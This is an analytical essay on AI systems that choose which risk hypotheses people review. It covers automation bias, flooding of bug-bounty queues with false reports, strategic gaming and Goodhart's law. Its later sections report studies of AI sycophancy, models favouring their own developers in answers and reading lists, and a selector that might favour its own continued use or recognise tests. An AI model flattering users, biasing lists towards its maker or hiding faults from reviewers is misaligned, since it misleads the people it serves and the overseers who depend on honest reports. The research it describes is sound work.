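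One group of screeners worked alone, a second saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each application, and a third also saw its written reasons. Some criteria were objective, meaning that a screener could check them against the application, and others were matters of opinion.

Screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. The written reasons made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry or failing it on objective grounds. But when its recommendation rested on subjective criteria, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they could read the reasons, and experts were as susceptible as other screeners.

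Lane and colleagues point out that the model generates such reasons as plausible text, just as it generates the verdict, and that they don't show how it reached that verdict. The reasons were therefore most persuasive where screeners were least able to test them. The experiment can't show whether the extra compliance led to worse decisions, because nobody knew which entries deserved to pass. An organisation choosing among crisis scenarios would have the same difficulty, and would find it just as hard to notice that its AI model was making reviewers stricter.

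People can also put effort into a review without checking the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents doing programming work, some of which contained silent defects. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed those defects, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied widely. An organisation therefore can't assume a review was sound because the reviewer spent half an hour on it, opened every file and felt sure of the result.

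### Why short and long lists both cause trouble

Suppose one selector sends reviewers 50 hypotheses, 45 of which are true. After a few weeks, the reviewers will have good reason to trust it. If they then accept false claims as often as Skitka's students followed wrong instructions, they will accept about three of the five false hypotheses. They are also less likely to look for dangers the selector left out.

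Another selector sends reviewers the 518 hypotheses from the earlier example, 19 of which are real. This list leaves out fewer dangers, but it contains 26 false hypotheses for every real one. Reviewers may start skimming the items or stop opening them.

Reviewers will tend to miss false claims on the short list and real dangers on the long list, because those items are rare there, even though they are the ones reviewers most need to notice. This is a prediction based on several separate experiments, and the balance between the two problems will depend on the reviewers and their workload.

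Default responses can ease this dilemma. If software automatically takes simple, reversible precautions against likely threats, reviewers can work from a list short enough to examine the evidence behind every item.

### Strategic warning and vivid scenarios

Richard Betts, a political scientist who studies intelligence failures, made a similar argument about warnings of war. A more sensitive warning system reduces the risk of surprise, but it "increases the number of false alarms, which in turn reduces sensitivity". Officials who have seen many false alarms may be slower to act on a real one.

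Probability matching shows how large this effect could be. Suppose ten real threats arise over some period, and officials respond to warnings only as often as warnings have proved true:

| | Strict system | Sensitive system |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats flagged | 6 | 9 |
| False alarms | 4 | 81 |
| Share of warnings that are real | 60% | 10% |
| Real threats that officials act on | 3.6 | 0.9 |

The sensitive system flags 50% more threats than the less sensitive one, but officials act on only a quarter as many. These numbers are invented, and Betts's point is an argument rather than a measurement. Officials with other sources of information might behave more like air traffic controllers than like Bliss's students.

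Warnings that work can also damage a system's reputation. Michael Handel, another scholar of intelligence, called this the paradox of the self-negating prophecy. If a warning leads a government to mobilise and the enemy calls off its attack, the warning looks like a false alarm. A selector that learns from whether harm occurred would also count such a warning as a false alarm.

The opposite worry, raised in a 2026 argument about nuclear crises, is that people will take AI-generated warnings too seriously. The argument concerns systems that simulate an adversary's intentions and how a crisis could escalate, perhaps with realistic images. Planners who repeatedly see detailed simulations of nuclear war may come to treat it as a normal possibility and write it into their plans. An ambiguous move by the adversary, such as a troop exercise, may then look like the start of a scenario they have already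 watched. If they respond by raising their alert level, the adversary may do the same, and the simulation will have helped cause the crisis it depicted.

This argument rests on theory, historical parallels and fictional scenarios, which don't show how often any of its steps would happen. One part of it, that detail can make a story seem more probable, has older experimental support. In the early 1980s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. This result falls far short of showing that a detailed story would lead a leader to order an escalation.

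AI advice may also encourage restraint. Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler have argued that unemotional analysis could help leaders understand an opponent and find ways to hold back. In a 2024 war game about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, players delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. They did not accept the advice uncritically, but delay can also be dangerous in a crisis.

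These arguments complicate the case for having a selector show people rare disasters. If a catastrophe occurred in two of 300 simulated runs, a vivid account of it may lead readers to mistake it for the forecast. Describing it in plain language next to the more common outcomes, with the assumptions that produced it, should reduce that risk without hiding the catastrophe.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

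Asking people to form their own view before they see the AI's is one of the better-supported remedies. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both laypeople and doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Doctors deferred especially strongly when an explanation came first. Reviewers could therefore read the evidence for a hypothesis and record a provisional verdict before seeing the system's score. This takes extra time, and it can't fully hide the result of selection, because reviewers know that every hypothesis on the list was selected as worth reading.

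Telling people that a machine is fallible does little by itself. The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid made mistakes and even overestimated how many, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. They chose sensibly when they read the computer's claim, the contrary evidence and the reliability of each source side by side. That was a written exercise without time pressure, so a busy reviewer might do less well. Still, the result suggests that a selector should show the best evidence against a hypothesis on the same screen as the hypothesis, instead of leaving reviewers to find it.

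Stating uncertainty may also help with the cry-wolf effect. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, people lose faith in volcano alerts fastest when they read each one as a prediction that an eruption will happen. The paper suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. An alert that gives a 10% chance of eruption is not wrong just because no eruption follows. But the stated probability has to be roughly right, and the language models that closed security alerts in Canale's simulation estimated their own confidence poorly.

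Explanations of an AI's output do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review also reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify, which fits the result on subjective criteria at MIT Solve. When the AI there recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they could see its reasons. Closer reading could equally have caused their disagreement or resulted from it. An explanation is probably most useful when it directs the reviewer to something they can check, such as a line of code or a shipping record, and least useful when it only makes the claim sound reasonable.

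Training has a partial effect. In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, those who learned about both kinds of automation bias made 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they made just as many omission errors. Telling students that they must verify the aid's advice had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every message or having a second person watch the screen. The last result is relevant to organisations that rely on a second signature. In the Pakistani trial, bad advice could still mislead doctors who had received 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

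The rare-target effect has been especially hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven attempts, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they were right. It also increased false alarms, so searchers may have become more willing to report a target without getting better at detecting one. More recent experiments had some success with planting test cases throughout the work, but this helped most with the kinds of target planted most often.

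## How outsiders can game the selection

People outside an organisation often gain if its reviewers see or miss a particular hypothesis. They can flood the queue to delay the review of real cases, exaggerate a case to get it selected, or make a real threat look harmless. Most of the evidence comes from companies that run bug bounties like the one curl ended.

### Flooding

Suppose a false report costs one cent to produce and takes an hour to check, so eight of them fill a reviewer's working day. If the reviewer takes reports in order of arrival, someone can send 800 false reports on Monday morning for $8, and a genuine report that arrives at noon will wait nearly 100 working days.

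Picking reports at random gives little protection against a flood of false ones. A reviewer who receives two genuine reports a day and has time to check eight will normally find both. If a sender spends 98 cents a day to add 98 false reports, the reviewer will spend most of the time checking those and find a genuine report only about once every six days.

Even with a filter, a sender can waste an organisation's time for little money. If the filter stops 95% of false reports, the sender needs 20 of them, at one cent each, to waste an hour. At Contrast Security's estimate of $36 per half hour, that hour costs the organisation $72, or 360 times what the sender spends. The two costs would be equal if the filter let through only one in 7,200 false reports.

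An hour per check is realistic. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) cites a conference talk reporting that Microsoft now receives about 10,000 vulnerability reports a month, ten times as many as before, and that an engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported flaw doesn't exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix has fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%, but that is still 2,400 reports a month, enough to occupy about 15 engineers full time. At the old volume, even a 42% share would have occupied fewer than three.

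Queues designed never to miss a real flaw are the most exposed to gaming, because a skilled person has to review every plausible report. Ellis, who helped build such queues at the bounty platform Bugcrowd, still thinks the principle is right. A wrongly dismissed flaw stays open, and the researcher who found it may not bother to report the next one.

In March 2026 Bugcrowd announced that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, not counting legitimate reports from traditional research. Some senders were beginners who submitted whatever an AI agent produced, and others ran automated pipelines. Security firms also sent thin reports from many fake accounts and used Bugcrowd's verdicts to train their own AI systems. These senders seem to have wanted bounties or training data. A thief could flood a queue in the same way to delay the repair of a particular flaw, but Bugcrowd doesn't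 describe this happening.

### Exaggeration

A sender with a minor finding benefits from making it look serious. This works best on selectors that rely on the sender's severity rating or on how convincing the text is. Apple says in its bounty guidelines that many AI-written reports claim serious problems without the required proof, and that investigating them can delay work on real problems.

Faster service for urgent cases can add to the temptation to exaggerate severity. HackerOne, another bounty platform, began moving the most critical reports to the front of its queue in the spring. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, reports that HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours in October. This helps in emergencies, but it gives every sender a reason to call a report critical unless HackerOne assesses severity itself.

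Competition for a fixed number of places makes exaggeration spread. *Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2022) studies settings such as college admissions, where an applicant's reward depends on their rank. The same problem arises if reviewers read only the top 50 reports. When most senders add two points to their severity scores, their order relative to each other stays the same, but honest senders drop. Honest senders then have to exaggerate too to regain their places.

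Exaggeration is probably harder to catch in scenarios than in software. Screeners at MIT Solve were most easily swayed by written reasons when the criteria were subjective. A lobby group that wants its scenario on a government's risk list could exploit this.

### Disguise

Intruders, fraudsters and spammers gain when a real threat looks harmless. A selector is exposed if it recognises harmless cases by features an attacker can copy. For example, intruders can read the exclusions in public detection rules and make their activity match them. Canale found that text written by attackers can also sway AI models that triage alerts.

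Successful disguises are hard to document because nobody notices them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses some of the best data available, review spam from the Brazilian social network Apontador. The spam was real, but the researchers had to model how spammers would change it to get past a filter. They assumed that some changes would hurt spammers more than others. For instance, removing a link to malicious software would defeat the message's purpose. A filter that took these differences into account beat a standard one, even when spammers gamed it only a little and the estimates of the differences were partly wrong.

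### How senders respond to a known rule

Strategic classification is the study of selection when those being scored change their behaviour to suit the rule. Hardt and colleagues introduce it with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school used this to choose pupils, parents could fill an attic with unread books, and the number of books would stop predicting how well pupils do.

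Suppose a selector passes every report that scores at least 7 out of 10. Getting a report read is worth $200 to its sender, and raising the score by one point without improving the finding costs $100. Any report that deserves more than a 5 is then worth inflating to 7. The organisation can respond by raising the threshold to 9, so that only reports that deserve more than a 7 are worth inflating to pass.

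Raising the threshold restores the intended cut-off but makes honest senders pay. A report that deserves a 7.5 used to pass unaltered, but now its sender has to spend $150 inflating it. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the average cost to deserving cases the social burden. They prove, for a broad class of costs, that an institution can't become more accurate by raising its threshold to counter gaming without increasing this burden.

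The burden can also fall unevenly. If newcomers have to pay $150 to raise a report's score by one point because they don't know what reviewers like, a newcomer whose report deserves a 7.5 would have to spend $225 to reach the cutoff, and gives up. An experienced sender whose report deserves only a 7.1 spends $190 and gets it selected.

Raising the threshold stops working when senders can inflate scores cheaply. If a language model can add a point for $10, every report can reach 10 and no threshold separates them. Senders may then have little reason to do better work. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can either improve or merely look better, and finds that those close to the threshold choose manipulation, which is easier but may fail, over improvement, which is harder but certain to succeed. For a bug report, improvement would mean confirming that the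 flaw exists. A selector therefore does better to rely on features that are hard to fake, even if easily faked ones predict well before anyone games them.

### What bug-bounty operators changed in 2026

On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software. Google said the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It has promised an update in early 2027. Intel has also stopped paying for reported flaws, according to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости*.

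Other operators kept their programmes open but made entry harder. GitHub (2026) announced a separate tier for proven researchers, and 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* describes new limits at Apple.

| Operator | When | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Bugcrowd | March–May | Bans for mass submission, identity checks for paid programmes, limits on open reports from accounts with poor records |
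| GitHub | May | Working demonstration required |
| Apple | June | Cap on each researcher's open reports, 30-day cool-off |
| GitHub | July | Lower public payments, invitation-only tier, few initial reports for newcomers |
| HackerOne | July–September | Identity checks for paid programmes, AI agents close clear-cut reports |

These rules haven't stopped the growth. HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, although Lee says that their quality is improving. It kept up partly by using agents, which now process close to half of all reports. If a researcher comments on a report that an agent closed, a person reviews it. This protects honest senders, but someone flooding the system could automate the comments too.

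The operators announced volumes and speeds, but not how many genuine findings the new rules kept out. We can therefore describe the expected drawbacks of each defence, but we can't yet tell how large most of them are.

### Demanding a working demonstration

Requiring a working demonstration makes false reports harder to produce and easier to check. It also limits exaggeration. GitHub now treats a report as incomplete if it says a flaw "could lead to" harm without showing that it does. Apple uses Target Flags, markers in its software that researchers capture to prove an attack works.

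However, requiring proof can't reduce the number of real reports. Martin (2026), in *Google stopped paying for tails*, points out that Google began asking for stronger proof in March and GitHub in May, but both still cut back their bounties. HackerOne's backlog of confirmed but unfixed flaws grew 21-fold in the year to March.

Martin, who writes for a security vendor, compares these reports to the rat tails that the French colonial government in Hanoi paid for in 1902 as proof of dead rats. People cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Google still pays for patches to its open-source projects, which Martin takes as a sign that programmes should pay for repairs instead of reports. That would discourage people from sending problems they can't fix, but someone who finds a serious flaw may not know how to repair it.

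Many serious risks outside software, such as a blockade, can't be demonstrated in advance, and nobody should test an attack on a working ventilator. If selection required a demonstration, the list would include only risks that people can safely demonstrate. For scenarios like these, it is better to require one piece of evidence that a reviewer can check, such as a contract showing that a factory has only one supplier.

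### Reputation, identity and limits

GitHub's invitation-only tier pays $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, compared with $10,000 in the public programme. Researchers can qualify for the tier with one critical finding or seven minor ones. Those without a sufficient record can initially send up to four reports. If each report from an honest newcomer has an even chance of being valid, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the four will be.

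The same allowance would let a flooder with 250 accounts send 1,000 reports, which would take 1,000 hours to check. Limits on new accounts therefore need identity checks to work. These checks take away anonymity, which may matter to an employee reporting a danger that their company wants to hide. Bugcrowd and HackerOne reduce this problem by requiring identity checks only for bounty programmes. Their vulnerability disclosure programmes are open to unverified senders, which leaves those programmes more exposed to flooding.

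A good track record is also weak evidence about whether an unusual claim is true. Someone who has correctly reported 50 small flaws may know nothing about sabotage, while a factory worker with no track record may have seen it happen.

A cap on open reports makes senders choose their best findings, and they may know better than the operator which ones they have verified. But it restricts a productive researcher as much as someone who floods the operator with poor reports. Bynario, an Italian start-up with seven staff, had reported 13 flaws to Apple in 2025 and early 2026. According to Bitdefender, it then built an AI scanner and sent more than 50 reports in three weeks, and Apple blocked further submissions. Apple had already patched at least one of Bynario's earlier finds. After the Financial Times asked about the case, Apple began reviewing Bynario's findings, which include a chain of flaws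 that could give an attacker full control of a Mac.

Apple says researchers can easily ask for a higher limit. Bynario's experience suggests this doesn't always work, though one case can't show how often it fails. Ellis accepts caps as a way to gain time but calls them a "Band-Aid", because a real flaw is a risk no matter who reports it or how many other reports they have sent.

Apple's guidelines are a better compromise because a researcher with a bad record can still get a report reviewed if the evidence is strong. Apple may stop processing a researcher's reports for 180 days after repeated ineligible submissions, but even then it will look at one that captures a Target Flag.

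### Deposits

An operator could charge a deposit and return it if the report proves valid. The table doesn't include this change, so the only support for it here is a calculation. Suppose a valid report earns $1,000. Without a deposit, a report that costs one cent is worth sending if its chance of success is above one in 100,000. With a $72 deposit, which covers an hour of checking, the chance must be above about one in 15.

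A deposit of this size would stop most speculative reports. A thief could still fill a reviewer's day for $576, but the lost deposits would pay for another reviewer if the operator could find one quickly.

Deposits can also deter honest people. A student who is half sure of a finding would gain on average by sending it, but may not be able to afford to risk $72. Deposits suit public warnings even less, because someone who expects no reward has little reason to pay for the chance to be heard. If the operator keeps the deposit when a report fails, it also has a reason to reject valid reports. The money should therefore go to someone else, even though the operator then can't use it to fund extra reviewers.

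### Secret and varying criteria

Hiding a selection rule may not stop outsiders from gaming it. Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often learn them from the decisions. The firms that sent reports to Bugcrowd from fake accounts did something similar when they used its verdicts to learn what counted as valid.

Secrecy can increase the selector's mistakes. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) calls the extra error from a secret rule the "price of opacity" and gives conditions under which publishing the rule is better. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, examine a rule that changes over time. People can't see the current version, so they respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. When they guess wrong, they may change their features in ways that mislead the selector without helping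 themselves. In some worst cases, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is between 0 and 1 and is higher when people give more weight to old rules. At *γ* = 0.9, that factor is ten. These worst cases come from a simplified model, so a typical organisation may be affected much less.

Publishing part of the selection rule may work better than publishing all of it or none. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) shows that partial disclosure can help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to pass too. A bounty program might publish what a good report must contain but keep secret how it detects fake accounts.

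An organisation can also make selection less predictable by filling a few places at random. Senders can't win one of these places by exaggerating, but they can improve their odds by sending many reports, because 98 false reports have 98 chances. If the organisation draws a sender first, and then one of that sender's reports, someone who floods the system has the same chance as everyone else. This again requires identity checks. Random selection also takes up some of the reviewers' time with reports that would otherwise rank low.

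## When the selecting AI pursues the wrong objective

A selector can give reviewers the wrong list even when no outsider is trying to manipulate it. Suppose a company's AI model ranks a real fault in the company's main product at number 900, and reviewers read only the top 50. The model may have assessed the evidence incorrectly. Its trainers may have chosen a poor proxy, such as how often reviewers open a report, which pushes dull faults down the list. Or the ranking may favour a particular outcome, such as higher sales for the company or the model's own continued use.

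Better evidence or a more capable model usually reduces honest errors, but a more capable model doesn't fix a poor proxy, because it only predicts the proxy more accurately. If the selector favours an outcome, its errors depend on who would be hurt by the truth, so replacing the company's name with a rival's should move the fault up the list. A single low rank could come from an honest error, a poor proxy or a favoured outcome, so telling them apart takes many comparisons.

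### How a selector learns its reviewers' tastes

Nobody can label training hypotheses with their true importance, so an organisation may train the selector on which ones reviewers open, approve or confirm. These records reflect the reviewers as well as the risks, because people may open reports with striking titles, approve conclusions they already believe and confirm claims they know how to check.

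Suppose a company generates 100 hypotheses about its software and 100 about its suppliers each week, and 10% of each kind are real. The reviewers are programmers, who confirm 90% of the real software problems they read but only 30% of the real supplier problems. At first they read 25 of each kind a week, and confirm 9% of the software hypotheses and 3% of the supplier ones. A selector trained to maximise confirmations then has them read 50 software hypotheses and none about suppliers.

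From that point it receives no more verdicts on suppliers. If a war closed a shipping route and 40% of the supplier hypotheses became real, the programmers would confirm 12% of them, more than the 9% for software. The selector should then switch to suppliers even by its own flawed standard, but its estimate for them would stay at 3%. A routine accuracy check wouldn't reveal this, because the selector correctly predicts that the programmers will confirm 9% of what it shows them.

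Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this difficulty in 2017 as the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), they showed that outcomes produced by existing human decisions can severely limit what anyone can learn about alternative decisions. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) describes a standard example, bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have failed to appear only if a judge releases that defendant. A similar problem in medicine, called verification bias, arises because doctors often give the definitive test only to patients they already suspect of having the disease.

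The problem is worse when reviewers know things the selector doesn't. Suppose 100 hypotheses look identical to the selector, but reviewers open only the 20 that fit something they have heard from colleagues, and ten of those are real. The selector would infer that half of such hypotheses are real. If nobody checks the other 80, the true share of the 100 could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly gives ranges for cases where the decision-maker sees more than the algorithm does. It can give a single figure only by assuming that the recorded information accounts for the selection and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because cases that people find easy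 to dismiss never enter the data. Someone therefore has to review a few hypotheses that the selector would have discarded, since more verdicts on selected ones don't solve this problem.

### Flattering the reviewer

People often approve of responses that agree with them, so training on approval also risks making an AI sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users or adopts their opinions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites evidence that people sometimes prefer such responses even when they are no more truthful. Research cited in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases across medical and mathematical questions. In 14.7% of cases, the model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed.

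Users may keep using a sycophantic model even when they have alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to continue with. They picked the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had no preference. People who picked it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found that people trusted and preferred validating models, and warns that this could reward developers for making models sycophantic.

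These studies tested conversations, so they don't directly show that a selector trained on approval would flatter a board by omitting threats to its favourite project. That inference is plausible, though, because the training signal is the same. A board confident in its suppliers would approve of a list without supplier failures, and training would reward the selector for that approval.

### Goodhart's law in a risk queue

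Goodhart's law is that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four ways this happens, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy matches the goal imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The same effect appears in a risk queue as the optimizer's curse, and the usual remedy is to shrink unreliable scores.

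In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works for ordinary cases but not for the extreme ones that selection favours. Among hypotheses with two to ten supporting documents, more documents may well mean the danger is more likely. But a hypothesis with 400 may describe a famous risk that several agencies already manage. Data on ordinary hypotheses don't show this failure, so it is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

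Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that informative answers tend to be long, so a selector may learn to prefer length and end up with answers that are longer but no better. In a risk queue, reports that quote an expert may describe real risks more often because people consult experts when a worry already looks serious. Telling the generator to quote an expert in every report would then add quotations without making the claims more likely to be true.

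Adversarial Goodhart is deliberate manipulation of the proxy, such as the exaggerated bug reports sent to bounty programmes. Developers can also cause it themselves by rewarding a generator whenever one of its hypotheses passes the selector, which trains the generator to exploit the selector's mistakes.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which optimizing a proxy too far is useless, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which version applies depends on how common very large gaps between the proxy and the goal are (the tail of the distribution).

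In the earlier list of 10,000 hypotheses with bell-curve errors, the top-scoring hypothesis had an average true value of 2.7. If the errors had very long tails, as in a Cauchy distribution, the top score would be almost entirely error, and the true value of that hypothesis would average about 0, no better than a random pick. If the largest errors also fell on the least important hypotheses, picking the top one would be worse than picking at random. This could happen if a generator gave its weakest hypotheses the most alarming details.

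### Choosing what others consider

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that people exercise power visibly when they take part in decisions and get their way, and out of sight when they help keep an issue from coming up for decision.

Bachrach and Baratz were criticizing Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut, which judged influence largely by who successfully proposed or vetoed policies. Dahl concluded that a citizens' commission had almost no power, because it neither initiated the mayor's proposals nor vetoed them. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike. The record of decisions would look the same in both cases.

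A company could misread its own records in this way. A selector that screens out 9,950 of 10,000 hypotheses has decided most of the outcomes, but reviewers will appear to be in charge if they make the final decision on the remaining 50 and overrule the selector on half of them. Bachrach and Baratz add that people can dominate a community without being aware of it, when nobody has seriously challenged their position. By the same reasoning, a selector could exercise this kind of power without intending to.

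Critics found the idea hard to test. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objects that it fails to distinguish covert control from a bias built into a community's institutions. The same distinction applies to AI selectors, which may be protecting their owners or following a poor proxy. Researchers can investigate it more easily in software than in New Haven because the discarded hypotheses are recorded, whereas nobody has a list of the proposals the mayor decided not to make.

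### Persuading a judge who understands the scheme

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that knowing how a biased adviser works is not enough protection. In the paper's example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to run, but must report the result honestly.

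Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation leads to convictions for 30%. The prosecutor can do better with one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 | Convict |
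| Result points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 | Acquit |

When the investigation points to guilt, the defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Because the judge requires only a 50% chance of guilt, the prosecutor can design the investigation to implicate innocent people too, up to the point where they make up half of those convicted.

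The judge gains nothing from the investigation. It leads the judge to correctly convict 30 of the 100 defendants and correctly acquit 40, but the judge would also have been right about 70 by acquitting everyone.

A developer could use the same method to get a product approved. Suppose 40 of every 100 products have a serious fault, and a board launches a product only if the chance of a fault is at most 20%. The developer chooses a safety test that all 60 sound products pass, along with 15 of the faulty ones. A product that passes has a 20% chance of being faulty, so the board launches all 75. With a perfect test, it would have launched only the 60 sound products.

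The board would benefit from choosing the test itself or credibly committing to a stricter standard. If it would launch only when the chance of a fault was 5% or less, the developer's best test could let through only three faulty products instead of 15. Publishing the details of the developer's test would not help, because the calculation already assumes the board knows them.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or conceal a result after seeing it. A selector that applies one fixed rule to every case fits this assumption better than a lawyer who can quietly drop a witness. But the assumption fails if the selector's owner can rerun it until the list looks harmless, and the owner can then mislead a board that trusts the published method.

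### When silence reveals bad news

A 1981 result in economics is more encouraging. Paul Milgrom showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may be unable to hide bad news by saying nothing. Suppose products have safety ratings from 1 to 10, all equally common. Each developer knows its product's rating and can prove it but can't fake it.

If every developer stayed silent, the board would assume the average of 5.5, so those with a 6 or more would do better to disclose. Silence would then suggest a rating from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 would disclose too. By the same reasoning, those with a 3 would disclose next, and then those with a 2. Only developers with a 1 gain nothing by disclosing, so the board correctly takes silence to mean a 1.

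The argument fails if the board doesn't know whether there was anything to disclose. Suppose half the developers have no rating because nobody has tested their product, and they can't prove that it's untested. Developers with a rating of 1 to 4 can then stay silent and pass as untested. A board that reasons perfectly would estimate a silent developer's product at 4.6, which is far too high for a product rated 1.

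Reviewers of a risk queue are usually in this second position. If none of their 50 hypotheses concerns the selector's developer, the generator may have looked for faults in the developer and found none, it may never have looked, or the selector may have discarded what it found. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a similar case, in which a furnace salesman has a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. The customer can't tell from the chart which other comparisons the salesman could have shown.

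An organisation can make omissions informative by listing subjects in advance and requiring a result for each, even if that result is "searched and found nothing". Requiring advisers to reveal their motives is less reliable. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) models a seller who discloses information partly to steer buyers towards more profitable goods. If buyers can see which goods are profitable, steering stops working, and the seller may disclose less.

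### A model that ranks its developer's faults

Conflicts of interest are strongest when a model ranks hypotheses about itself or its developer, as may happen when a company uses its own models to audit its products. The closest evidence comes from a preregistered experiment in *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026). Finke and Casper used 25 prompts to ask 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. AI judges then scored how favourable each response was. The analysis compared each model's treatment of its own developer with its treatment of the other companies, adjusting for how bad each story was.

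| Developer | Favouritism towards itself, as a share of the largest possible |
|---|---|
| xAI | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek | 8.2% |
| Anthropic | 4.7% |
| OpenAI | 3.6% |
| Alibaba | 0.4% |
| Meta | −0.3% |
| Google | −1.1% |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the last three are consistent with no favouritism. Even effects that look this small can matter a great deal when selection is strict. If scores follow a bell curve and only the top 50 of 10,000 hypotheses pass, lowering the scores of hypotheses about one company's faults by a fifth of a standard deviation nearly halves their chance of selection, from 0.5% to 0.27%.

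The experiment doesn't explain the favouritism. Finke and Casper suggest that a company may have trained it in deliberately, that it may be a side effect of training on text by the company's employees, or that a model may have developed the goal of protecting its developer. The last possibility is the most worrying and has the least evidence. For all four companies with a clear effect, the newest model showed the least favouritism. That could be progress, coincidence, or a sign that newer models are better at recognising tests.

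*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to selection. A user was choosing between an interesting job at one AI company and a better-paid but duller one at another, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One such paper argues that employees can make a dull job more interesting by reshaping it. Claude Fable 5 listed that paper in 50% of responses when the duller job was an offer from Anthropic, its developer, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic for the duller job. All the Claude models tested leaned towards Anthropic, while OpenAI's models showed no bias and Google's leaned slightly against Google.

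A reader of one such list would be unlikely to notice the bias, because every paper on it could be real and relevant. Most models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of responses. Fable 5 did so in 54.6% when the offer came from Anthropic. That is more honest, but the user still gets the biased list. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

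The pattern is less consistent when models write code. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) measured how much more often models chose their own provider's products. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Google by 19 percentage points when asked directly and by 39 when it worked as an agent. But when asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned against Google by 4.5 points, and one Amazon model leaned against Amazon by 14. An organisation therefore can't assume that a model favours its maker, and needs to measure any bias before correcting for it.

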